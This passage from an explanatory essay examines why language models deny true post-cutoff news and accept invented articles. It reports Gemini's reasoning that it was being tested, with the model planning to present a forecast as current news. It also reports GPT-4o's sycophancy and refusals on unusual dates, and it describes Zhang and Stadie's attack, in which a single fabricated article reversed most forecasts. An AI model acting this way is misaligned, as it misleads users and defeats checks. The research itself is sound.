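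*Wired* had supplied only a question, so the chatbots had no evidence of the capture unless they searched. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024. On 5 January, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably failed earlier because the system is inconsistent about when it searches. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that Perplexity's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

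Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, got better answers from ChatGPT within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem. Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right, because the companies do not disclose how they decide which questions need a search. The improvement may have been uneven. In an article updated on 5 January, Republic World (2026) still called ChatGPT's answer ambiguous but found that Gemini, Grok and Perplexity answered accurately.

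The Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) describes forum posts from people who gave ChatGPT screenshots of the news, only for it to call them fakes or rumors. These reports are secondhand, and the newspaper gives no count. They describe a model misreading genuine screenshots, which is a different failure from the one *Wired* found, where the model had only a question and so lacked evidence.

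The best-documented example of misreading is in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026). Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, a Venezuelan opposition leader, had received the 2025 prize. It replied that she had not, and that he was probably thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she had won in 2024. Earp then pasted in a *New York Times* sentence that mentioned her Nobel. The model called the sentence "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and said that the paper should print a correction.

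A model has some reason to doubt that a foreign army has captured a president, since this rarely happens, but it had much less reason to doubt that Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Nobel committee names a new peace laureate almost every year, so a model that had learned nothing about the 2025 award should have expected an unfamiliar answer. The Sakharov Prize made the model's denial more convincing, because a true fact about a similar award made it seem plausible that the newspaper had made a mistake.

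A model with access to search can still treat a true report of change as false. In February 2026, a user published extracts from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displays alongside its answers. The model had found pages from 2026 about who led the American Department of War, and its reasoning described them as possible satire or an alternate reality. For a question about the vice president hosting a talk show, the reasoning concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing the model. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, which the reasoning treated as further evidence of a test.

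Gemini still correctly told the user who led the department, and its final answers were nearly always reasonable. Judging by the displayed reasoning, it answered as if the pages were true without accepting that they were. Not accepting them can still affect the answer. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model planned to write a forecast and present it as current news.

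### How often do models reject true news?

These cases show that the error happens but not how often, and fact-checking scores may not show that either. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, asked seven models to judge claims as true, false or "unknown". They compared results for claims from before 2024 with those for claims from after the models' cutoffs.

| Model | F1, older claims | F1, newer claims | "Unknown", older claims | "Unknown", newer claims |
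|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9 | 64.4 | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.8 | 54.2 | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 48.7 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9 | 45.4 | 8.3% | 29.8% |

GPT-4o's fall, which the paper describes as a loss of accuracy, was in F1 scores averaged over true and false claims, so it does not show that the model disbelieved true news. Accepting false claims would also lower the score, and the greater share of "unknown" answers may account for some of the fall. The newer claims were also different from the older ones and may have been harder to judge.

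The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the truth, another measure in the paper, was almost exactly zero on the newer claims. GPT-4o may have been guessing, but a model that called every new claim false, or every one true, would also score zero.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o web search, it corrected 53% of its earlier mistakes. This supports the view that missing information causes many of the errors. But to save money, they retested only the claims it had misjudged, so they could not measure how often search turns a right answer into a wrong one.

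*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) also found that models were undecided about a large share of the individual claims they checked. The claims came from 92 news stories with false content, which two models wrote from prompts such as one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. Admitting ignorance about a recent event is different from telling a user that it never happened, so a benchmark that counts both as failures will exaggerate the problem.

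Models do not distrust everything recent. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared models' credibility ratings for 466 genuine news items published since September 2024 with their ratings for 490 false claims that fact-checkers had already examined. Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data end well before then, rated the genuine items 2.18 points higher on average. Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o mini showed similar gaps. However, the two sets also differ in format and source, so the models may have been responding partly to professional news style.

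Newer models still have trouble recognizing genuine news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five recent models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, with news from 2026. Without documents, every model answered "unknown" to all 20 questions about that year's events, so none had a stored belief about them. When asked whether particular passages were fabricated, the models labeled the invented ones as fabricated, along with nearly half of the genuine ones.

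Models would deny news at a different rate in ordinary conversation, because the question used here raises the possibility of fabrication, and a user who pastes in an article usually asks something else. The result does show that recent models still cannot tell a surprising but true report from an invented one by reading it.

Suppose 3% of articles are fabricated, matching the rate of false claims assumed for Rossi and Bianchi, and a model flags all of them along with half of the genuine articles. About 6% of the flagged articles would be fabricated. A system that discarded every flagged article would lose about 16 genuine articles for each fabrication it caught.

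### Invented events that models accepted

Models used invented news articles in their forecasts even though the same models called the articles fabricated. Zhang and Stadie built systems that forecast share prices and the outcomes of events in sports, politics and the economy. For each question, they had a language model write one article in the style of a news agency, reporting an invented event that favored a particular outcome. The article contained no instructions and no forecast. Adding it to a model's context reversed 74–82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, depending on the model.

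Genuine articles in the same position changed the forecasts only a third as often as the invented ones, so adding just any article would not have had the same effect. This difference doesn't show that the models preferred falsehoods, because the researchers had designed each invented article to push the forecast in one direction, and ordinary news isn't written to do that.

The attack's success also depended on the subject. Across three forecasting systems, invented articles reversed 63–88% of opposing forecasts about politics but only 31–51% of those about sports. The systems that searched most thoroughly were in some ways more exposed. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search an archive containing one invented article. Both found the article in about 90% of runs.

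One of these systems has a supervisor step, in which the model reviews several forecasts before settling on one. This step flagged the invented article's weak sources, but the system had no rule for acting on the warning. A system can therefore detect a sign of forgery without changing its answer. The researchers also published two invented articles that supported opposite outcomes. The model usually gave a confident forecast based on whichever article it weighed more heavily, even when its written explanation mentioned the conflict. The researchers had expected the forecast to become less certain.

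Defenses against invented articles can also reject genuine ones. Zhang and Stadie combined a filter that removed suspicious passages with a method that split the archive between separate runs. Together they stopped attacks that used up to four articles but discarded 39% of the genuine news. The filter on its own also let through genuine articles in which the researchers had changed a single figure. Most of such an article is true, and it may agree with everything the model can check.

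False claims can also reach a model through the user's question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave each chatbot 100 news questions that contained a false premise. GPT-5 accepted the premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. The chatbots often searched for information that fitted the premise instead of checking it. In a related error, some answers to questions without a false premise reconstructed what "must have happened" from the model's earlier beliefs, although the source the model had found reported something else.

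To find out whether models are more gullible about events after their training cutoff, researchers have to compare false claims about those events with false claims about earlier ones. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) includes such a comparison, although its purpose was to make a model treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge, so that researchers could test how it behaves when it believes something false. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in the prompts of small models, mainly Qwen3-8B, and further trained some versions to rely on such facts. Some of the facts were about events before the model's cutoff, and others had later dates.

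The specially trained models attributed the later facts to the prompt more often than the earlier ones. Sutradhar and Roger explain that a model with no knowledge of its own about these events cites the only source it has. Their "belief rate" counts an answer as a failure if it names the prompt as its source, even if the answer relies on the fact, so a low rate does not mean the model rejected the claim. For someone who asked about Bianchi, an answer that says where the information came from is better than one that presents it as common knowledge.

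In one published example, a model did the reverse. It presented the false fact as established knowledge, invented an authority to support it, and dismissed the true account as outdated. The model had been right before, and nothing in the world had changed. It mistook a falsehood for an update, as a model would if a forged document led it to list Rossi as the agency's former head. Because the researchers had trained the model to adopt whatever the prompt contained, the example does not show how often ordinary models make this mistake.

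The researchers also used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. In the original, untrained model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly when an answer relied on a false claim in the prompt than when the claim was absent. The original model also nearly always mentioned the prompt when it relied on such a claim, so it seems to have been using the claim without accepting it.

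A model can have grounds for doubting a report of an event it has never heard of. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gave a language model false claims about eight events it did not know and asked it to name the basis for each verdict. In the 240 claims selected for the main experiment, the model cited general knowledge for 122 and no reliable basis for 108. General knowledge is a sensible reason to reject the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people, but it is less useful for judging a report about Maduro, because real events can be as unusual as invented ones.

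### Why do models reject true news?

Missing search results are the best-supported explanation for why ChatGPT did not know about Maduro's capture. They do not explain why it denied the capture, because a model with no information about January could have responded that it had none. They also do not explain why ChatGPT rejected a newspaper passage that Earp had pasted in, or why Gemini doubted pages it had found itself. Three other explanations have been proposed, with varying evidence.

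One explanation is that the model does not know the date. The verb tense tests described earlier support this, since models given no date tended to place the present near the end of their training. The explanation also fits Gemini 3's argument with Karpathy. But supplying the date is not always enough. In the later Gemini case, the model had the right date but treated it as part of a fictional scenario.

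*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports experimental evidence that dates can disrupt a model's answers. The standard prompt format for Llama models states a cutoff of December 2023 just above the current date. When researchers changed the current date to one in the mid-twentieth century, a Llama model scored 18.8 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge, largely because it refused to answer. One refusal included the claim that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date. Changing the stated cutoff to 1900, before the supposed current date, eliminated the loss.

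The researchers used only 96 questions for these comparisons, and the questions were not about recent news. Other model families with similar prompt formats showed no significant loss. The experiment therefore shows that a strange combination of dates can make some models refuse to answer, but it does not show that missing dates cause models to deny real events.

Another explanation is that training models to resist false premises also makes them resist true premises they cannot check. Perplexity's reply about Maduro and ChatGPT's first reply to Earp both read like corrections of a misguided question. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that, across four sets of questions, methods that made models better at rejecting false premises consistently made them worse at answering questions with true ones. The researchers traced the harm to the fact-checking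 step, which often rejected premises merely because it could not verify them.

That is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from methods added to a model's question-answering process, not from an experiment on how developers train commercial chatbots. The chatbots' results are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at catching false premises in the news test and also doubted real search results, as this explanation would predict. GPT-5 accepted most false premises, yet a later model in the same family confidently denied that Machado had won the prize. Levante-EMV mentions rules programmers have set to make models doubt sensitive political news, but cites no source.

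The remaining explanation is that the model suspects it is being tested. The direct evidence is that Gemini repeatedly raises this possibility in its displayed reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger caution that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so Gemini could have disbelieved the news because of the dates and then rationalized its disbelief as suspicion of a test. Suspicion and the assumed date could also reinforce each other, since a model that assumes it is 2024 will find a prompt dated 2026 suspicious. Real evaluations, including Zhang and Stadie's, sometimes contain invented news, so the suspicion is not absurd. To find out whether it causes the error, researchers would have to vary how strongly a model suspects a test while keeping the news and the date the same.

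## What should a model say when it cannot tell?

A model that can't tell why a document contradicts its stored belief still has to answer the user. It could follow the document by default, keep its stored belief until something confirms the document's claim, or weigh the two case by case. Developers' published rules contain elements of all three.

### Following the document

The best argument for following the document is that a model has no other way to learn about events after its training cutoff. In the calculation for Rossi and Bianchi, the document had a 94% chance of being right about the current head, so a model that accepted it would seldom be wrong. AGM revision and Katsuno and Mendelzon's update also require accepting the new information.

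Developers rely on this policy when they put facts in a system prompt. The prompt for Claude 4.6 still included Donald Trump's inauguration. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the model would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, because it combined its training cutoff with what it had learned about his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic says the training data for both 4.6 models ends in August 2025, seven months after the inauguration, so the prompt apparently had to supply a fact that the training data should have covered. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026.

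A developer can fix one famous fact this way but can't list the head of every agency. The policy also fails when the document is the outdated source, as when a single old guideline overturned most of GPT-5.5's correct medical answers.

### Keeping the stored belief

The argument for waiting is that anyone can write a document. A stored belief may rest on hundreds of pages by different authors, while the user has supplied one page. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, a single invented news article reversed most of the forecasts.

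OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives this policy some support. Under the Spec, a model should not change its position solely to agree with the user, and the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model can still change its answer because of evidence, such as a dated article, but a user's insistence mostly doesn't count as evidence.

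Waiting for confirmation is of little use if the model dismisses any evidence that would confirm the report. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, describes a user whose script had produced output dated 2025. Gemini's displayed reasoning called the date "far in the future" and attributed it to a wrong clock on the user's machine. When the user stated that it was 3 April 2025, the model considered a typing error, a test and a wrong clock as explanations, then replied that its "internal system clock" showed 2024. Another participant pointed out that language models have no such clock. The model had checked the user's report against its own assumption and treated the result as independent evidence.

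This can waste a user's time even when nobody has asked about the date. One participant warned that people troubleshooting a computer network may look for a clock fault because the model keeps reporting one.

### Weighing the two

The Model Spec comes closest to the third policy. It asks models to be open about what they know and how confident they are, especially where a reasonable user would find the information surprising or consequential. By default, text inside a supplied document has no authority as an instruction, but it can still be evidence. A model can ignore a web page's command to forget its earlier instructions and still believe the page's claim about Bianchi.

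OpenAI later revised these rules in August 2026, clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October it reorganized the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of company announcements.

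Anthropic gives its chat models some of the information they need to weigh a report. The Claude 4 prompt that Willison examined includes the current date. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison of two later prompts by elvec1o, shows a date, a section on the knowledge cutoff and a new section named "search_first" at the top of the behavior rules. These prompts apply to Anthropic's own apps, and according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to them do not reach the API, the service through which other companies build on Claude. Those companies therefore have to supply the date themselves.

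Published rules are weak evidence of what models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too eager to agree with users, which the Spec prohibits. OpenAI attributed this partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward agreement, such training could also lead a model to accept the claims in any document they paste in.

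No published experiment appears to compare the three policies in the same model, either as prompts or as training. The nearest results come from work on classifying disagreements among documents, where telling models the correct type of conflict made their responses much better, but giving them types predicted by a model made no clear difference. Better instructions may therefore help mainly when the type of conflict has already been identified correctly.

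### Accepting part of a report

A document can report two changes when only one of them is possible. Katsuno and Mendelzon's update has to accept both, but in July 2026 Aravanis and Koutras proposed a version that can accept part of the new information or none of it.

In their example, someone tells a robot to put a cup on the table and fill it. The cup may be intact, or it may be lying broken on the floor, and a broken cup can't hold anything. The method works as follows:

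1. For each world the agent considers possible, list the worlds that could really come next. These are its credible worlds, and they always include the starting world itself.
2. If the new statement is true in at least one credible world, accept the whole statement from that starting world.
3. Otherwise, replace it with a weaker statement that follows from it. For the broken cup, "on the table and full" becomes "on the table".
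4. Move to the closest credible world or worlds in which the accepted statement is true.
5. Combine the results from all the starting worlds.

In the earlier notation, with C_w for the credible worlds of w and f_w(μ) for the part of μ that the agent accepts from w:

[ψ ◇ μ] = the union of min([f_w(μ)] ∩ C_w, ≤w) for every world w in [ψ]

Two earlier methods, by Fermé and colleagues, also use credible worlds but treat the new statement as a single unit. The four methods treat the broken cup differently:

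| Method | Result if the cup was broken |
|---|---|
| Katsuno and Mendelzon's update | The cup is on the table, broken and full |
| Credibility-limited update | The agent drops the possibility that the cup was broken |
| Consistent credibility-limited update | The cup is still on the floor, broken and empty |
| Selective credibility-limited update | The cup is on the table, broken and empty |

The second result would be right for a reliable report that the cup is now full, but it is wrong for an order, because telling a robot to fill a cup is no evidence that the cup is intact.

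Aravanis and Koutras prove that an operator can be constructed in this way exactly when it satisfies a weakened set of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates and one new postulate. The replacement for U1 requires an agent that starts from a single world to accept some consequence of the new statement, and to end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had heard only that consequence. The new postulate requires the agent to be consistent about what it finds credible. If it accepts one statement and a second is still possible afterwards, it must also accept the second when it hears it directly. U3, which guarantees consistent beliefs, holds only if the weakened statement is always true in some credible world. Ordinary update is the special case in which every world is credible and the agent never weakens a new statement.

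The theory is about formal operators, so applying it to a language model is an extension. Suppose a model is certain that Rossi heads the agency and was born in Turin. A document reports that Bianchi has replaced Rossi and that Rossi's birthplace has changed to Bologna. In every credible world, Rossi was born in Turin. Ordinary update accepts both changes. Credibility-limited update leaves no possible worlds, so the model's beliefs become inconsistent. The consistent version of credibility-limited update rejects both changes. Selective update can accept that Bianchi now heads the agency and keep the belief that Rossi was born in Turin.

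It doesn't have to, however. Aravanis and Koutras also define a stricter version, which forbids the agent to weaken a statement more than necessary. If only two people could hold the job and only two places could be the birthplace, even this version lets the model accept either "Bianchi heads the agency" or "the document's two claims are both true or both false". Since the claim about the birthplace can't be true, accepting the second statement makes the model also reject the claim that Bianchi heads the agency. This choice resembles the earlier assumption that documents are either entirely accurate or entirely fabricated. The postulates allow both choices, so the model can decide between them only if it knows how documents go wrong.

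The method also can't correct an old mistake, which would require revision. If the document merely states that Rossi was born in Bologna, and it is right, a model that applied this kind of update would still keep Turin, because Rossi was born in Turin in every credible world.

### When the cause can stay open

A model doesn't always have to work out why a document contradicts what it learned. The table applies the earlier probabilities to three questions, again assuming that Rossi and Bianchi are the only candidates.

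| Question | Rossi has left (90%) | Rossi never was head (4%) | The document is false (6%) | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who heads the agency now? | Bianchi | Bianchi | Rossi | Bianchi, 94% |
| Who headed it in March 2025? | Rossi | Bianchi | Rossi | Rossi, 96% |
| Has the head changed since the cutoff? | Yes | No | No | Yes, 90% |

To name the present head, the model only has to decide whether to trust the document. To name the head in March 2025, it also has to judge whether its old belief was once true, because an accurate document is compatible with either name. It can be fairly confident about March only because old errors are rare in this example. If 10% of its stored beliefs were wrong, the chance that Rossi was head then would fall to 81%.

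A person's birthplace doesn't change over time, so the model only has to decide whether the document or its memory is right. With the earlier numbers, the two are about equally likely to be right, so an honest answer has to leave the question open.

### Sample answers

Suppose the user supplies an article dated 5 October 2026 that calls Bianchi the head of the agency, gives Bologna as Rossi's birthplace and does not mention a handover. If the user asks who heads the agency, a good answer would be:

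> Bianchi is the head, according to your article of 5 October 2026. My training data had Rossi as head in March 2025, so she has probably left since then. The article doesn't give a date for the change.

If a lawyer asks who signed the licensing decision of March 2025, the emphasis changes:

> Rossi probably signed the decision. In my training data, she signed it as head of the agency. Your article names Bianchi as head in October 2026 but doesn't cover 2025. I'd check the signature on the decision before relying on this.

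For the birthplace:

> I can't tell where Rossi was born. Your article of 5 October 2026 gives Bologna, while my training data gave Turin, and I can't trace the source of that. If both refer to the same Rossi, one of them is wrong. Her birth record would settle it.

The first answer allows for the possibility that Rossi never had the job, but doesn't state it because the chance is only 4%. The second does, in effect, address it by directing the lawyer to the signature. The third avoids "was previously Turin", which would present a disagreement as a change that could not have happened.

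All three answers date the old information by what it describes, not by the model's cutoff. A model should cite its cutoff only if the developer has supplied it, since models often get their own cutoffs wrong. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024, which the user considered far too early for a new model.

### When is it worth searching?

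The model could often search before it answers. The Model Spec describes a similar choice, in which a model unsure what a user wants must weigh the risk of acting on incomplete information against the drawbacks of asking.

Suppose the penalty is 5 points for denying a true report, 10 for accepting a false one, and 1 for the time and money spent on a search, which always finds the right answer. If p is the chance that the document is right, following it has an expected penalty of 10 × (1 − p), and keeping the stored belief has an expected penalty of 5 × p. The second row of the table is for a user who is about to send the agency's head a legal notice, where a wrong name from either source has a penalty of 100.

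| Question | Chance the document is right | Follow the document | Keep the stored belief | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency, casual question | 94% | 0.6 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Head of the agency, legal notice | 94% | 6 | 94 | 1 |
| Rossi's birthplace | 40% | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The model should accept Bianchi without searching in the casual case and search in the other two. With the ordinary penalties, searching is worthwhile when the chance that the document is right is between 20% and 90%.

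The option to search also protects a model that has the date wrong. If the model assumes that no time has passed since its cutoff, it gives the report about Bianchi only a 40% chance of being true. Without a search, it would keep Rossi, because that has an expected loss of 2 rather than 6. If it can search, it would do so at a loss of 1 and find out about Bianchi. This works only if it accepts the results, which Gemini was slow to do in February 2026.

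Real searches are less reliable. If a search on the birthplace points to the right city 90% of the time, the expected loss from searching and any remaining errors rises from 1 to 1.8, slightly less than the expected loss from keeping Turin. At 85%, it is 2.2, so the model should answer without searching. A search that finds ten copies of the user's article adds almost no evidence, because the copies share any mistake in the original.

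### Does so much dating and hedging make answers worse?

A model can add too many caveats. A user who asks for the head of an agency wants a name, and if every answer carries a warning, the user can't tell which answers are doubtful. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model updated in March 2026, list fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements and attribute the changes to user feedback, though they give no figures. The Model Spec also warns against "excessive qualifications" on questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. Models already tend to hedge too much between old and new figures.

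Dating an answer is different from hedging it. "Bianchi, as of October 2026" is as direct as "Bianchi" and easier to check, while "this information may be out of date" applies to almost anything a model could write. The date also lets someone who reads the answer a year later judge how far to trust it.

A model could also use the invented losses to decide when to add a caveat. Suppose reading a caveat counts as a loss of 0.5 points for the user, and the caveat halves the loss if the answer is wrong. In the casual case, following the document has an expected loss of 0.6, so a caveat reduces it by only 0.3 and the model should leave it out. For the birthplace, if the model can't search and answers "Turin", the expected loss is 2, so a caveat reduces it by 1 and is worth including. By this standard, the first sample answer could stop after its first sentence unless the user has reason to care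 about Rossi. If every source agrees on a person's birthplace, the answer needs neither a date nor a warning.
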